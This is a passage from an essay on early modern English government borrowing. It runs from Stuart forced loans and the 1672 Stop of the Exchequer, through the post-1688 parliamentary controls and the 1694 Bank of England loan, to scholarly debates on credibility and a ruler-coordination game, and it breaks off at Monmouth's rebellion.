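The early Stuarts built no such reputation. North and Weingast list four forced loans between 1604 and 1625, and the Crown broke the terms of every one.

| Loan | Amount | Yearly interest | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1604–05 | £111,891 | 10% | About £20,000 still unpaid in December 1609 |
| 1611–12 | £116,381 | 10% | £112,000 still unpaid in July 1616 |
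| 1617 | £96,466 | 10%, cut to 8% in 1624 | Unpaid until 1628 |
| 1625 | £60,000 | 8% | Unpaid until 1628 |

In 1617 James I took a one-year loan from London. When it came due, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years, and the lenders were made to agree to another renewal each year. In 1624 the Crown cut the interest rate without asking them.

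War does not explain most of this, since England was at peace for much of the period, but the Crown was still short of money. In 1617 it spent £486,000 and took in £450,000, and it covered such gaps by selling land, which reduced its income in later years. It also had less to fear from angry lenders than the ruler in the example, because a threat to stop lending works only if lenders are free to refuse, and the Crown could force them to lend again. When Charles I raised another forced loan in 1626, some of those who refused went to prison, and others faced service abroad.

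James treated buyers of titles in the same way. He offered the rank of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. By 1614 he had raised £90,000. He then sold more than that number at lower prices, which had fallen to £220 by 1622. By the 1630s the Crown could not borrow in London or abroad.

Charles II did better for a time. After the monarchy returned in 1660, his Treasury kept a register of loans and repaid them in order from particular taxes. According to the introduction to British History Online's *Calendar of Treasury Books, Volume 3, 1669-1672* (1908), the Treasury scrupulously honoured these commitments until 1672. In one half of 1671 it repaid £234,367.

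But from 1669 the Treasury also issued paper orders, payable from future taxes, without receiving loans in return. Government departments used the orders to pay their bills or sold them to bankers. The taxes behind the orders were already committed a year or more ahead.

In early 1672 Charles wanted a large new loan for the navy, for a war against the Dutch. The bankers refused, according to MoneyWeek's *The king's run-in with his bankers*. Charles then suspended payment on the paper orders, supposedly for a year. The suspension, known as the Stop of the Exchequer, froze about £1.17 million that he owed to a small group of bankers. He kept paying many other creditors, and British History Online lists loan repayments of about £78,000 in the following half-year.

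The introduction to the *Calendar* defends the king. Parliament had promised him £1.2 million a year, but the taxes it granted brought in only £800,000 to £900,000, and by 1672 he owed more than £2 million. He probably could not have paid everyone on time, but he could still choose whom to pay. While the bankers were lending, he had a reason to pay them first. Their refusal to lend more was sensible, since the taxes could not cover his existing debts, but it removed that reason.

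War made Charles's need for money more urgent, but kings at war are not always desperate. Barzel points out that a ruler may attack because funds have become cheap, in which case he may value the future more than he did in peacetime. Charles chose this war, so it is weak evidence of what a king does when his survival is at stake. The wartime defaults that North and Weingast cite are better evidence.

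Charles eventually turned the frozen debt into long-term loans. Much of the interest on them was still unpaid in 1688, shortly before Parliament gained some control over the Crown's money.

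## Shared control of money, law and courts in England after 1688

The Stuart kings defaulted on their debts even though they would need to borrow again. In November 1688 William of Orange, a Dutch prince married to James II's daughter Mary, landed in England with an army. James fled to France, and an elected assembly offered the throne to William and Mary jointly. Over the next dozen years Parliament gained a say in most of the decisions that a king could use to cheat his creditors.

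North and Weingast explain the effect of this shared control in terms of *veto players*, people or bodies who must consent before anyone can change a rule. A Stuart king could stop paying a debt by giving an order. After 1688, they argue, the king needed the consent of a Parliament that represented people with wealth to lose. With that consent, the government could still change its agreements in a crisis.

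### Taxes, spending and law

The Bill of Rights, which became law in December 1689, made it illegal for the Crown to levy money without a grant from Parliament, or for longer than Parliament had granted. Charles I had collected customs duties without consent, and in the 1630s higher duties almost brought in enough for him to rule without calling Parliament. The Bill also made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, which took away the obvious means of collecting an unlawful tax.

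Parliament then kept William short of permanent income. It had given Charles II the main customs duties for life, but in 1694 it gave William the same duties for only five years, as British History Online's *An Act for making good the Deficiences of several Funds therein mentioned* records. The *Taxation (No. 3) Act 1694*, passed in the same session, granted him a tax of four shillings in the pound for a single year. William was at war, so he had to call Parliament again before the tax ran out. This gave him a stronger reason to meet Parliament than the Bill of Rights, which stated only that parliaments "ought to be held frequently". The Triennial Act of 1694 required a new Parliament at least every three years.

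The Crown kept some discretion over calling and disbanding Parliament after 1688, although North and Weingast write that it had none. In August 1689, when the Commons had annoyed William, he talked of suspending the session, and then of dissolving Parliament and choosing a new one. An adviser's notes of the conversation, printed in British History Online's *Introduction* to the Treasury records, show that he plainly thought the decision was his. But if he sent the members home, he would get no new taxes until he recalled them or summoned a new Parliament.

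Parliament also gained the right to audit government spending, which North and Weingast say it had never had before. Under the procedure they describe, only the Crown could propose spending, and Parliament could grant money only for those purposes. An audit let members check, before voting on a new grant, whether the king had spent the last one as he had promised.

The Bill of Rights does not mention loans, but Parliament gained control over the terms of government borrowing during the war with France that began in 1689. It wrote each new long-term loan into an Act, together with a new tax to pay the interest, so only another Act could change the terms.

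This would have been little use to lenders if the king could set statutes aside, as James had done. The Bill of Rights therefore made it illegal to suspend a law without Parliament's consent. It also condemned James's use of the dispensing power, by which kings exempted particular people from a law. It declared James's special court for church matters illegal, along with any court like it.

Earlier kings had relied on courts of this kind to enforce their proclamations. The most important was the Star Chamber, which could reverse a judgment that had gone against the Crown. North and Weingast count the end of these courts among the gains of the Revolution, though they note that Parliament had already abolished the Star Chamber in 1641. The Bill of Rights made it harder for a later king to set up a similar court.

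### Judges the king could not dismiss

A lender who sued over a diverted tax would want a judge whose job was safe. The early Stuarts had dismissed judges who ruled against them, including two chief justices, Coke and Crew. North and Weingast write that after the Revolution judges served during good behaviour instead of at the king's pleasure. However, Parliament took much longer than this suggests to make the rule law.

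According to the notes to *Massachusetts and the Judges* (1985), an article on judicial independence in an American colony, in early 1689 the assembly that offered William the throne drafted a clause giving judges tenure during good behaviour. The clause was meant for the Declaration of Rights, which later became the Bill of Rights. The assembly presented the Declaration as a list of ancient rights, and nobody could plausibly call this one ancient, so the assembly dropped the clause. Parliament left it out of the Bill as well.

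William opposed putting judges' tenure into statute. In 1692 he also vetoed a bill that would have guaranteed each of the twelve judges £1,000 a year, though he had a respectable reason, since the money was to come from his own hereditary revenue.

Parliament protected judges' tenure in the *Act of Settlement (1700)*, which it passed in 1701 (the official date follows the old calendar). The clause was to take effect only after William and his successor, Anne, had both died, and Anne lived until 1714. Until then, judges had only the security that the monarch chose to write into their commissions. The Act therefore can't explain why people lent to the government in the 1690s.

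Under the Act, the king could remove a judge only if both Houses of Parliament asked him to, and he could refuse. An earlier proposal would have let either House make the request. Lawyers later disagreed about whether the Houses had to prove misconduct. If they did not, the king and Parliament together could dismiss a judge because they disliked his rulings. Either way, the clause stopped the king from dismissing judges on his own, as the Stuarts had done.

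### Following one loan

In 1694 the government had spent its first million-pound loan secured on new taxes and wanted another £1.5 million for the war. The Act authorising this loan, which British History Online prints in full, imposed duties on shipping and, from 1697, extra duties on drinks including beer, cider and brandy. It set aside £140,000 a year from the proceeds. Of this, £100,000 was for people who together lent £1.2 million, a return of about 8.3%. The government would raise the remaining £300,000 of the loan by selling annuities, which paid a yearly income for life.

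Lenders put up the £1.2 million in about two weeks and became shareholders in a new company, the Bank of England. The Bank handled the government's loan accounts and passed on the interest.

The interest was paid from taxes collected at the customs and excise offices. The commissioners there had to keep this money apart from the king's other income and pay it into the Exchequer, the royal treasury, every Wednesday. A commissioner who diverted any of it lost his post, could never hold public office again, and owed the full amount to anyone who sued him for it. Anyone, including a suspicious lender, could inspect the account books free of charge.

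The Auditor of the Exchequer set aside five sevenths of each week's money for the Bank, and he and his colleagues faced similar penalties if they did not pay it out. The Treasury had to order the payments each year without waiting for a further warrant from the king, so William could not stop them by refusing to sign. If the duties brought in too little, the Treasury had to make up the difference from any royal revenue that Parliament had not already assigned to another purpose.

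William appointed these officials and could replace them. But replacements would face the same penalties, so he would have needed people willing to risk ruin for him. The weakness in this safeguard was that a lender would have had to win a lawsuit against the officials in the royal courts at Westminster, where no statute yet protected the judges' tenure.

William could not lawfully cancel the debt without a new Act, which either House could refuse to pass. Under the 1694 Act, Parliament could end the arrangement after August 1705 by giving a year's notice and repaying the full £1.2 million with any arrears. The Bank would then cease to exist.

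Private loans from the Bank would also have let William bypass Parliament, so the Act barred it from buying Crown lands and from lending to the Crown except against revenues on which Parliament had authorised borrowing. Any member of the Bank who agreed to a forbidden loan would forfeit three times its value, and whoever informed on him would receive a fifth of the penalty. For an illegal loan of £100,000, the member would owe £300,000 and the informer could collect £60,000.

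Schelling had pointed out that a commitment is weak if someone can pay its holder to release it. William would have had to compensate the directors for a risk much larger than the loan, and pay everyone else who knew about the loan more than the reward they could claim.

The Bank also made it easier for lenders to act together against a king who defaulted. North and Weingast argue that once loans to the Crown passed through one company, a default would have endangered the money the government was still drawing. They quote the historian Macaulay, who wrote that the Bank would have had to stop payment at once if it no longer received its interest. But the government had other lenders, and in 1696 Parliament authorised a second bank, the National Land Bank.

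In the 1690s, lenders lost money mainly because taxes brought in too little. In the parliamentary session of 1696–97, the government estimated that a dozen of the taxes and revenues behind its loans would fall short by a total of £5,160,459. The tax on marriages, births, burials, bachelors and widowers accounted for £648,000 of this. According to the Act on British History Online, holders of claims on these revenues often had to sell at a great loss.

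This was very different from the king taking the money, but a lender who had to sell lost just as much. The penalties on officials could not help her, because the officials had nothing to hand over. Only Parliament could grant more tax, and it extended the customs duties and other taxes to August 1706.

According to North and Weingast, a separate fund began covering shortfalls on particular loans in 1698, so lenders no longer depended on the yield of a single tax. The Bank of England's shareholders had had some similar protection since 1694, but it came from the king's spare revenue, which might run out.

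### Why Parliament did not take the king's place

The king and Parliament could together repeal any of these Acts, so Hobbes's argument that a sovereign can release himself from his own laws applied to them jointly. North and Weingast accept that Parliament's motives were no better than the king's, so they have to explain why it did not rob people in his place.

Parliament occasionally tried to restrict its own later Acts. vLex's *Bank of England Act 1708* describes a law about Exchequer bills, a kind of short-term government debt. With a stated exception, the government was to issue no more bills, "either with or without the Authority of Parliament", until it had paid off the existing ones. But a later Parliament could have repealed that law too.

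North and Weingast give more weight to the number of bodies that had to agree. The House of Commons granted money, the House of Lords had to assent, and the king could veto any Act. Suppose each has a one-in-five chance of favouring default in a given year. If the king can default alone, lenders who need an average return of 5% will charge about 31% interest. If all three must agree and they decide independently, the chance of default drops to 0.8% and lenders will charge about 5.8%.

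The extra vetoes reduce the risk of default less if one body controls another. If the Commons always vote as the king wishes, the chance of default in this example rises to 4%, and lenders ask for about 9.4% interest. In the 1680s the Crown had come close to controlling the Commons by giving many boroughs new charters that took the vote away from its opponents. Of the 104 members these boroughs elected in the middle of the decade, only one belonged to the Whigs, the party that had led the opposition to the Crown.

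The Bill of Rights said that elections ought to be free, but it set no penalty for interfering in them. Parliament took a more practical step in the *Bank of England Act 1694*, which forbade excise officers to interfere in parliamentary elections. The loan raised under the Act depended on those officers, who worked for the king and had reason to visit every brewer in the country.

Lenders also sat in Parliament. Another Act of the same session barred members of the Commons from managing or collecting taxes, and some people wondered whether they could still be members of the Bank. The 1694 Act made clear that they could. A member of Parliament with £5,000 in the Bank would lose money by voting for a default, whatever he thought of the king. Many of the people who paid his interest through taxes on beer could not vote.

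Landowners also sat in Parliament, but they were less reliable allies of the lenders because they paid heavily for the war. North and Weingast instead stress the commercially minded Whigs in the ruling coalition, who wanted the government to interfere as little as possible in business or the courts. The two argue that if Parliament had tried to control trade as the Stuarts had, it would have clashed with independent judges. This protection was limited because English judges had to apply the laws Parliament passed, and it depended on the Whigs continuing to want strong courts.

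North and Weingast's other reason is that Parliament lacked the means to confiscate property, having destroyed in 1641 the central administration that Charles I had used to enforce his changes to property rights. Many groups would have opposed even a small replacement, for fear that it would grow. England did have a central excise office with the power to inspect and fine, but its officers collected a tax that Parliament had set for everyone who brewed beer. They had no authority to seize a particular merchant's fortune because the government needed money.

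These checks on Parliament later weakened, as North and Weingast acknowledge. The settlement's designers worried much more about restraining the Crown than about protecting it from Parliament. As the Crown lost power in the later eighteenth century, its veto restrained Parliament less. North and Weingast still credit the system with balancing power for well over sixty years.

The balance lasted partly because kings stayed strong for so long. British History Online's *Introduction, Part 3* stresses William's personal control of his government, and says that it took another century for government to become answerable to Parliament. Parliament was least able to act as the Stuart kings had while the king could still refuse it.

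### Did William bind himself?

North and Weingast write that these institutions were "forced, often violently" upon the Crown. On this reading, the Crown did not bind itself. The kings who had used the power to default never agreed to give it up. The people who defeated them set the terms and presented them to William and Mary with the offer of the throne. According to the Bill of Rights, the couple accepted the crown in accordance with the assembly's resolution, though the text does not call the list of rights a condition.

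William also exempted himself from some of the limits. The Act of Settlement stopped a king from using a pardon to block an impeachment, by which Parliament tried ministers and officials. It also stopped a foreign-born king from taking England to war for his other territories without Parliament's consent. William, a Dutchman at war with France, might have found that restriction awkward, but like the judges' clause it applied only after he and Anne were dead. Jens Arup Seip's remark that politicians try to bind only others, never themselves, fits this Act well.

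But William had more choice than a defeated king. He had come with an army and had sent out the letters that summoned the assembly. He assented to the Bill of Rights ten months after he accepted the throne. In return for sharing power, he got the taxes and loans he needed to fight France. North and Weingast think this exchange made the settlement stronger, because a king with enough money has less reason to break his promises. They write that the exchange suited William so well that he and Parliament set many precedents for sharing power.

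The Bank owed its existence to both William and Parliament. In June 1694 he promised to incorporate the lenders if at least half the money came in. In the draft charter, in Distant Reader's *The Schedule containing the Draught of the Charter mentioned in the Commission*, he creates the Bank partly under the Act and partly by royal prerogative. He used this old Crown power to set up a company whose members would face ruin if they lent to him without Parliament's approval.

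1694 is therefore a stronger example of self-binding than 1689. When William accepted the throne, he agreed to do without powers he had never held as king. In 1694 he was already king when he accepted a new restriction because it would bring in £1.2 million, much as the ruler who borrows 100 gains by exposing himself to a penalty.

William III accepted shared control because he could not pay for the war with France without Parliament. Earlier, the Statute of Monopolies of 1624 had barred the Crown from selling monopolies over existing trades, but James I and Charles I found ways around it for as long as they did not depend on Parliament for revenue.

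## What England's borrowing record shows

The English government owed about £1 million in 1688, £16.7 million when the war with France ended in 1697, and £78 million by 1750. North and Weingast read this growth, together with a fall in the interest rate on long-term loans, as a sign that lenders believed the government would keep its word. Economists and historians have argued about that reading ever since, partly because it combines several claims. Lenders may have lent more without charging less. Public debts may have become safer while private property did not, and all of this may have had little to do with the constitution.

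### How much people lent

Hardly anyone disputes that lending rose. Government debt grew from 2% or 3% of a year's national income in 1688 to about 40% in 1697. William wanted the money for war, but the Stuarts had also fought wars and had never borrowed nearly as much, so war doesn't explain why lenders gave it to him.

Higher taxes account for part of the rise. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) reports that tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685 and had reached three times that by 1700. On these figures, the debt grew from about eight months' taxes in 1688 to about three years' taxes in 1700, when it stood at £14.2 million. Lenders were therefore trusting the government with much more money than its extra income could explain.

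A government can also run up debt by not paying its bills, so its total debt is weak evidence that people trust it. Long-term loans with taxes set aside to pay them are better evidence. Cox finds none before 1693, £1.2 million in 1695 (when the government owed £8.4 million in all) and £29.6 million in 1715. But the 1715 figure includes navy debts that the government was struggling to pay and, in 1711, converted into shares in a new South Sea Company, whether or not the holders wanted them.

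Britain was also catching up with Holland. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that Britain owed less per head than Holland until about 1780.

### What they charged

The evidence on interest rates is much less clear. These are some of the long-term loans that North and Weingast list:

| Date of the Act | Amount | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|
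| January 1693 | £723,394 | 14% |
| March 1694 | £1,000,000 | 14% |
| March 1694 (Bank of England) | £1,200,000 | 8% |
| July 1698 | £2,000,000 | 8% |
| March 1707 | £1,155,000 | 6.25% |
| July 1721 | £500,000 | 5% |
| March 1728 | £1,750,000 | 4% |
| May 1731 | £800,000 | 3% |

The largest drop in the interest rate, from 14% to 8%, happened within a single month, so it can't show that lenders had learned to trust the government. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, points out that the Bank's shareholders also received the right to issue banknotes, which made them willing to accept less interest. Later lenders made similar bargains. Until the late 1740s, the government owed more than 90% of its long-term funded debt to three chartered companies, and the interest rate doesn't include the value of their privileges.

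Sussman and Yafeh found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and political instability. The rates also rose and fell with Dutch rates, so some of the movement had nothing to do with British politics. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

Borrowing had already become cheaper in London before 1688. *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century* (Sussman, 2022) examines 2,184 loans from the account books of the Corporation of London, the City's government, which raised them between 1638 and 1683. The average interest rate fell by 3.5 percentage points between 1640 and 1680, to 4%, and briefly matched the Dutch rate. Sussman attributes this partly to falling rates across Europe and partly to the City's debt becoming easier for lenders to resell.

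In the late 1670s, by contrast, Crown debts that Charles II had stopped paying in 1672 traded at prices that implied a return of about 15%. The government did not borrow at 4% until the 1720s, about forty years after the City had done so. London's lenders had long been willing to offer that rate to a borrower they trusted.

Lenders trusted the City enough to lend to it at 4% in 1681, but it stopped paying interest in 1683. A low rate shows only that lenders expect to be paid.

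The comparison with absolute monarchies is awkward for North and Weingast's theory. Cox quotes the historian Stephan Epstein's figures for the early 1690s, when the English Crown was paying 10% on short-term loans. The Dutch Republic could borrow long term at 3% to 3.75%, which fits the theory, but France, an absolute monarchy, could do so at 5%. Epstein thought English rates later fell because England adopted financial methods that the rest of Europe already used.

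Cox replies that the delay was political. Continental kings had broken their parliaments and controlled taxation, so they could promise future taxes to lenders on their own authority. In Castile, the Crown's long-term debt rose from 5 million ducats in 1515 to 83 million in 1600, while its revenue rose about fifteenfold. The Stuarts had neither broken Parliament nor come to terms with it, so lenders could not count on them to raise a new tax if the old ones fell short. On this account, a king could become a better credit risk by gaining power as well as by giving it up, because lenders care about a ruler's ability to pay as well as his willingness.

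Cox also thinks interest rates are a poor measure of distrust. Lenders who doubt a ruler mostly lend him less, or for a shorter time, because a higher rate gives him more reason to default. Nobody voluntarily made the Crown a long-term loan before the Revolution, so there is no earlier long-term rate to compare with the later ones. Once the market existed, the cost of long-term debt fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699. Short-term rates fell less, from 10% to between 7% and 9%. The peace of 1697 probably caused some of this improvement.

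In *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, the opening chapter of his book *Marketing Sovereign Promises*, Cox tries to explain why rates stayed high for so long if lenders trusted Parliament. He divides the value of a government's promise into two parts:

value = *P* × (worth if the government is held to its terms) + (1 − *P*) × (worth if it can rewrite them),

where *P* is the chance that it can't rewrite them. Suppose that a king's promise would be worth 90 if he were held to it and 40 if he could rewrite it, and that the chance of each is one half. Lenders will pay 65 for it. Parliament then raises *P* to 0.9, but sets aside too little tax, so that the promise is worth only 70 even if the government sticks to its terms. Lenders will now pay 67. The price has barely moved, although the risk of bad faith has fallen from one half to one tenth.

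Cox argues that this is roughly what happened. The government reliably paid the debts that were backed by enough tax revenue and had first claim on it, while the others piled up and caused two crises in the first 25 years. This explains how interest rates could be high even as the government acted in greater good faith, but it would not have comforted a lender holding one of the weaker debts. Cox says Parliament left those weaker debts short of money for political reasons, because it refused to grant long-term taxes until it had taken control of spending from the Crown.

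Lenders also had to consider whether the new regime would survive. The Jacobites wanted to return the throne to the Stuart king James II or his heirs, who would have had little reason to repay money that William had borrowed to fight James's French allies. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, describes how John Wells and Douglas Wills tested for this fear by looking for breaks in share prices when a Stuart return became more likely. Such a test can show that investors preferred the new regime to the old one, but not that they valued its constitution, since even a Stuart who accepted the Bill of Rights might have refused to honour William's debts.

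### Whether private property became safer

North and Weingast thought that the government's promise to its lenders was part of a wider commitment to private rights. The economic historian Gregory Clark tested this by studying returns on property. If people fear confiscation, they will buy land or houses only at a price low enough to give them a high return. When that fear fades, returns should fall. Clark used records of assets that charities held between 1540 and 1837, including land, houses, tithes and private bonds, and found no such fall after 1688.

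Private loans did not become cheaper either. Sussman cites Stephen Quinn's work on Child's Bank, which charged an average of 4.55% between 1680 and 1689 and more after the Revolution. North and Weingast had written that private rates roughly followed public ones. These figures are harder to interpret because until 1714 lenders could not legally charge more than 6%, however risky they thought a borrower was.

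In his article, Cox objected that charities' assets were a bad test, since a greedy king would probably have gone after something else first. In his later book, he concedes that the common law already protected land ownership well before 1688, so he would not expect returns on land to change. This position fits Clark's results better, and it leaves little of the claim that the Revolution rescued ordinary property from the Crown.

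Getting permission to use property in new ways did become easier. Someone who wanted to build a toll road or make a river navigable needed a legal right, which either the king or Parliament could sell, and a king could later sell a competing right to somebody else. After the Revolution, developers dealt only with Parliament, which sat more often and had better committees for handling their requests. The share of proposed laws that passed rose from 30% or less between 1660 and 1688 to 59% between 1701 and 1715.

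Investment rose after 1688. Cox reports that Dan Bogart found investors completed about as much road and river improvement in the 15 years from 1695 to 1709 as in the 85 years from 1604 to 1688. Average investment more than doubled, from £5,000 between 1660 and 1688 to £11,600 between 1689 and 1749.

Parliament also passed more Acts about particular estates. Family settlements stopped many landowners from selling or mortgaging their land, and an Act could lift the restriction. Several recent writers, Geoffrey Hodgson among them, think this power to rearrange property mattered more than any new protection for it. The Acts benefited living owners but undid limits that earlier owners had meant to last. Julian Hoppit, who studied confiscation by the state, concluded that property rights became less secure after 1688.

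### Whether the constitution was the cause

Murrell doubts that 1688 was a turning point. He collected 58 series of figures, recorded every year or every ten years, on subjects such as prices, production, inventions, books and the work of the courts. For each series, he tried every possible year as a dividing line and chose the one that best separated an earlier average from a later one. If the Revolution had transformed England, many of these breaks should have come soon after it.

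Twenty-nine of the 58 breaks came before 1688, compared with about 16 expected by chance. Another 18 came between 1688 and 1710, exactly the number chance would predict. Of the 32 statistically significant breaks, 13 came before 1688, compared with an expected 9. Murrell concludes that England was changing gradually throughout the later seventeenth century, and that the Bill of Rights mostly restated rules already in force.

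This is good evidence against a sudden transformation of English life, but weaker evidence about government borrowing, which could have changed abruptly without affecting the price of wood. The 58 results also overlap, because Murrell tested 24 of the measures twice, once for level and once for growth.

Cox looks for the break in Parliament's control of money. He began by asking how much of a king's income Parliament could take away simply by letting taxes expire. If taxes worth *T* a year run out in *n* years, the king's permanent income is *M* a year and *r* is the rate at which he discounts the future, the threat is worth this share of his income:

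*T* / (1 + *r*)^*n* ÷ (*M* + *T*).

William received about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox counts £0.69 million as permanent. Parliament could cut off the other £2.21 million within a year. At a discount rate of 10%, losing that amount a year from now is equivalent to losing £2.01 million today, or 69% of his annual income. For James II the figure was 7%.

Parliament's part in borrowing grew just as sharply. The loans it authorised each year averaged about 5% of the Crown's income under Charles II (from 1672) and James II, and about 75% in the first years of William and Mary. War does not explain the whole increase, since the figure was still 46% in 1699–1700, after the peace, and had not risen during Charles's Dutch war of 1672–74.

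Cox differs most from North and Weingast on this control over new loans. They stress that Parliament could stop the king from cancelling a debt. Cox replies that no veto can prevent a default when the money has run out. If the taxes behind a loan fall short, the king, the Lords or the Commons can each cause a default by refusing to approve another tax. A veto over new loans works earlier, by stopping the king from making promises that Parliament has not agreed to fund.

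Once Parliament could withhold money so easily, it could also punish its misuse. But a threat to stop paying for an army in the field was hard to believe, because carrying it out might lose the war. So Parliament came to target the king's ministers instead. The king had to act on their advice, and Parliament could refuse funds until he dismissed a minister whose advice it disliked. Cox considers this arrangement, known as ministerial responsibility, the settlement's greatest achievement, although the Bill of Rights does not mention it. It developed gradually until 1706, so it can explain the lending of the 1710s better than that of the early 1690s.

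Epstein and another historian, Patrick O'Brien, give more weight to older changes. They point out that England rebuilt its tax system during the civil wars and after 1660, and that Parliament legally controlled all taxation well before William arrived. Cox accepts this, but notes that tax receipts drifted down between 1665 and 1685 and rose steeply only after the Revolution. He argues that Parliament became willing to grant more once it could see how the king spent the money and could cut him off if he misspent it.

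The effect of the war is harder to separate from that of the constitution. William refused to share control of long-term borrowing until 1693, when the war had left him desperate and his customs revenue was about to expire. He might have kept refusing if there had been no war, but even with the war, he might have borrowed on his own terms if Parliament had not controlled his taxes.

According to Murrell, England was closer to bankruptcy between 1690 and 1715 than it had been in 1672, yet the government officially suspended payment only in 1672. He thinks the law had little to do with this difference. Charles II was at odds with Parliament over religion and foreign policy, and defaulting was one of the ways he fought it. He had secretly promised Louis XIV of France that he would later convert to Catholicism, in return for money that would make him less dependent on Parliament. William and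 his parliaments mostly agreed about the war, so neither had as much to gain by defaulting.

A constitution may also reflect a balance of power that already exists. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) traces the settlement to the rise of commercial farming and of landowners who did not depend on royal favours. If so, a country that copied England's laws but had no such landowners would not get the same results.

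Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, notes that other European countries also had medieval institutions that could restrain a monarch. He cites research from the same year arguing that, by the eighteenth century, England was the only European country to combine a powerful state with strong limits on its rulers. Lenders needed both, because a weak government could not have collected the taxes it had promised them.

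Lenders lost confidence in the English government in 1710, although the constitution had not changed. That year the Tories took over the ministry and then won a landslide in the Commons. They disliked the growing debt and the land tax that paid for it, and many of them were hostile to the Bank of England. The Bank's shares fell by 20% between July and the beginning of November, and the government had to pay more for long-term loans. England had been at war since 1702, so war alone does not explain the sudden rise in borrowing costs. In 1711 the Tory government forced the navy's creditors to accept South Sea shares.

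Stasavage argues from this that lenders were safe only when their allies held enough power. Most members of both Houses were landowners, who could have lowered their own taxes by defaulting. People with money in finance made up only 10% to 15% of the Commons, but they belonged to the Whig party. Whig landowners needed their votes on religious toleration, the Protestant succession and war with France, and supported repayment in return. Between 1708 and 1710, a Whig majority even raised the tax on land.

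To check the pattern, he compared interest rates from 1690 to 1730 with party control of the two Houses, allowing for the amount borrowed, inflation, lottery prizes attached to some loans and the general downward trend. A change from complete Tory to complete Whig control was associated with interest rates about two percentage points lower. He had few loans to work with, and the Whig victory of 1715 came soon after the war ended, so peace may explain part of the difference. *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage 2007) uses further statistical evidence to argue that credibility became secure in 1715, when a long period of Whig rule began.

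The institutions still mattered in his account, because they gave lenders more places to resist. Between 1701 and 1708 the Whigs lacked a majority in the Commons but had one in the Lords, which was probably enough to protect the Bank's privileges, and interest rates stayed low. Queen Anne could remove that protection by creating new peers, and in 1712 she created twelve, all Tories, which ended the Whig majority in the Lords. Even then, the government did not openly suspend payment on its debts.

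Stasavage also gives an example from France, where the government's creditors had little voice in the national assemblies. In 1715 someone proposed limiting the French king's power much as England had limited William's. The purpose was to make it easier to repudiate the royal debt.

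## The threat of removal and how subjects and supporters coordinate

Queen Anne stayed within the law when she packed the House of Lords. A ruler willing to break the law can also dismiss judges, close a parliament or arrest its members. A written limit lasts only if he has some reason not to do these things.

### What holds a ruler to the institutions

Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why a popular president, fighting a war most of the country thinks necessary, would obey a constitution that got in his way. He thinks lawyers' usual answer, that the courts would stop the president, still leaves unexplained why, in Matthew Stephenson's words, "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels".

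James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers". He told Thomas Jefferson in 1788 that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, nothing on paper would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's imprisonment. He hoped to protect rights by giving power to people who would have their own reasons to respect those rights.

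Levinson points out that Madison's plan works only if the people who hold power want what the constitution requires and nobody can take that power away from them. Madison didn't explain why either condition would hold. If a majority can ignore a rule against seizing property, it isn't obvious why it can't also ignore a rule that gives a second chamber a veto.

Levinson nonetheless argues that rules about who decides can become harder to overturn than rules about what the deciders may do. One possible reason is that people who lose one vote expect to win others under the same procedure. But that expectation doesn't restrain a ruler who has an army and doesn't intend to hold another vote.

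Law professor Josh Chafetz replied that Levinson overlooks political morality. People may also obey a constitution because they feel obliged to accept what their community has decided. This is probably true of many people, and a shared sense of duty also lets each person expect others to object when a ruler breaks the rules. But a ruler who is about to break them evidently doesn't feel that duty strongly enough, so whether the limit holds depends on how everyone else responds.

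### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats defending rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his game, a ruler can wrong either of two groups. Each group then decides whether to resist, and the ruler stays in power unless both do.

Suppose that each group earns 10 a year, that the ruler can take 4 from a group, and that resisting costs a group 1 whether or not it works. If both resist, the ruler falls and the victim gets its money back. After he takes 4 from group A, the groups end up with these incomes:

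| | B resists | B submits |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A 9, B 9 | A 5, B 10 |
| **A submits** | A 6, B 9 | A 6, B 10 |

B is better off submitting, whatever A does. A can see this and knows it would be resisting alone, so it submits too. The ruler keeps the 4, although the groups could have removed him by giving up a total of 2.

B has more reason to help A if B might be the next victim. Suppose that when the groups don't defend each other, the ruler picks his victim each year by tossing a coin, so that each group loses 2 a year on average. Suppose also that A will help B later only if B helps A now. B can then give up 1 today to avoid an average loss of 2 in every future year, which is worth doing at any discount factor above one third. A ruler who expects both groups to resist takes nothing, so neither group has to give up the 1.

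For this to work, the groups must agree on what counts as a wrong. A tax that looks like robbery to the people who pay it may look like a fair contribution to defence to everyone else. If B isn't sure that A would consider B's losses a wrong, B can't count on A's help later and has less reason to help A now. A clear public line deals with this, because each group can see when the ruler has crossed it and knows that the other can too. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, likewise argue that people can punish collectively only if they share a standard of what deserves punishment.

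A ruler can still break up the alliance by always robbing the same group and sharing the proceeds. If he takes 4 from A every year and gives B 2 of it, B gets 12 a year. If B resisted, it would get 9 this year and 10 a year afterwards, so it prefers to submit no matter how patient it is. A clear line doesn't help A, because B already sees that the ruler has crossed it and still gains by submitting.

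### How James II lost both parties

James II had this kind of advantage when he became king in February 1685. Between 1679 and 1681 the Whigs had tried to bar him from the throne because he was Catholic, and the Tories had defended his right to inherit it. Charles II then drove many Whigs out of politics, and the Tories dominated the Parliament that met in James's first year.

That summer the Duke of Monmouth, an illegitimate son of Charles II, led a rebellion. According to Koyama, thousands of ordinary people joined him, but he lacked coordinated support among the elite, and James's army crushed the rebels at Sedgemoor.

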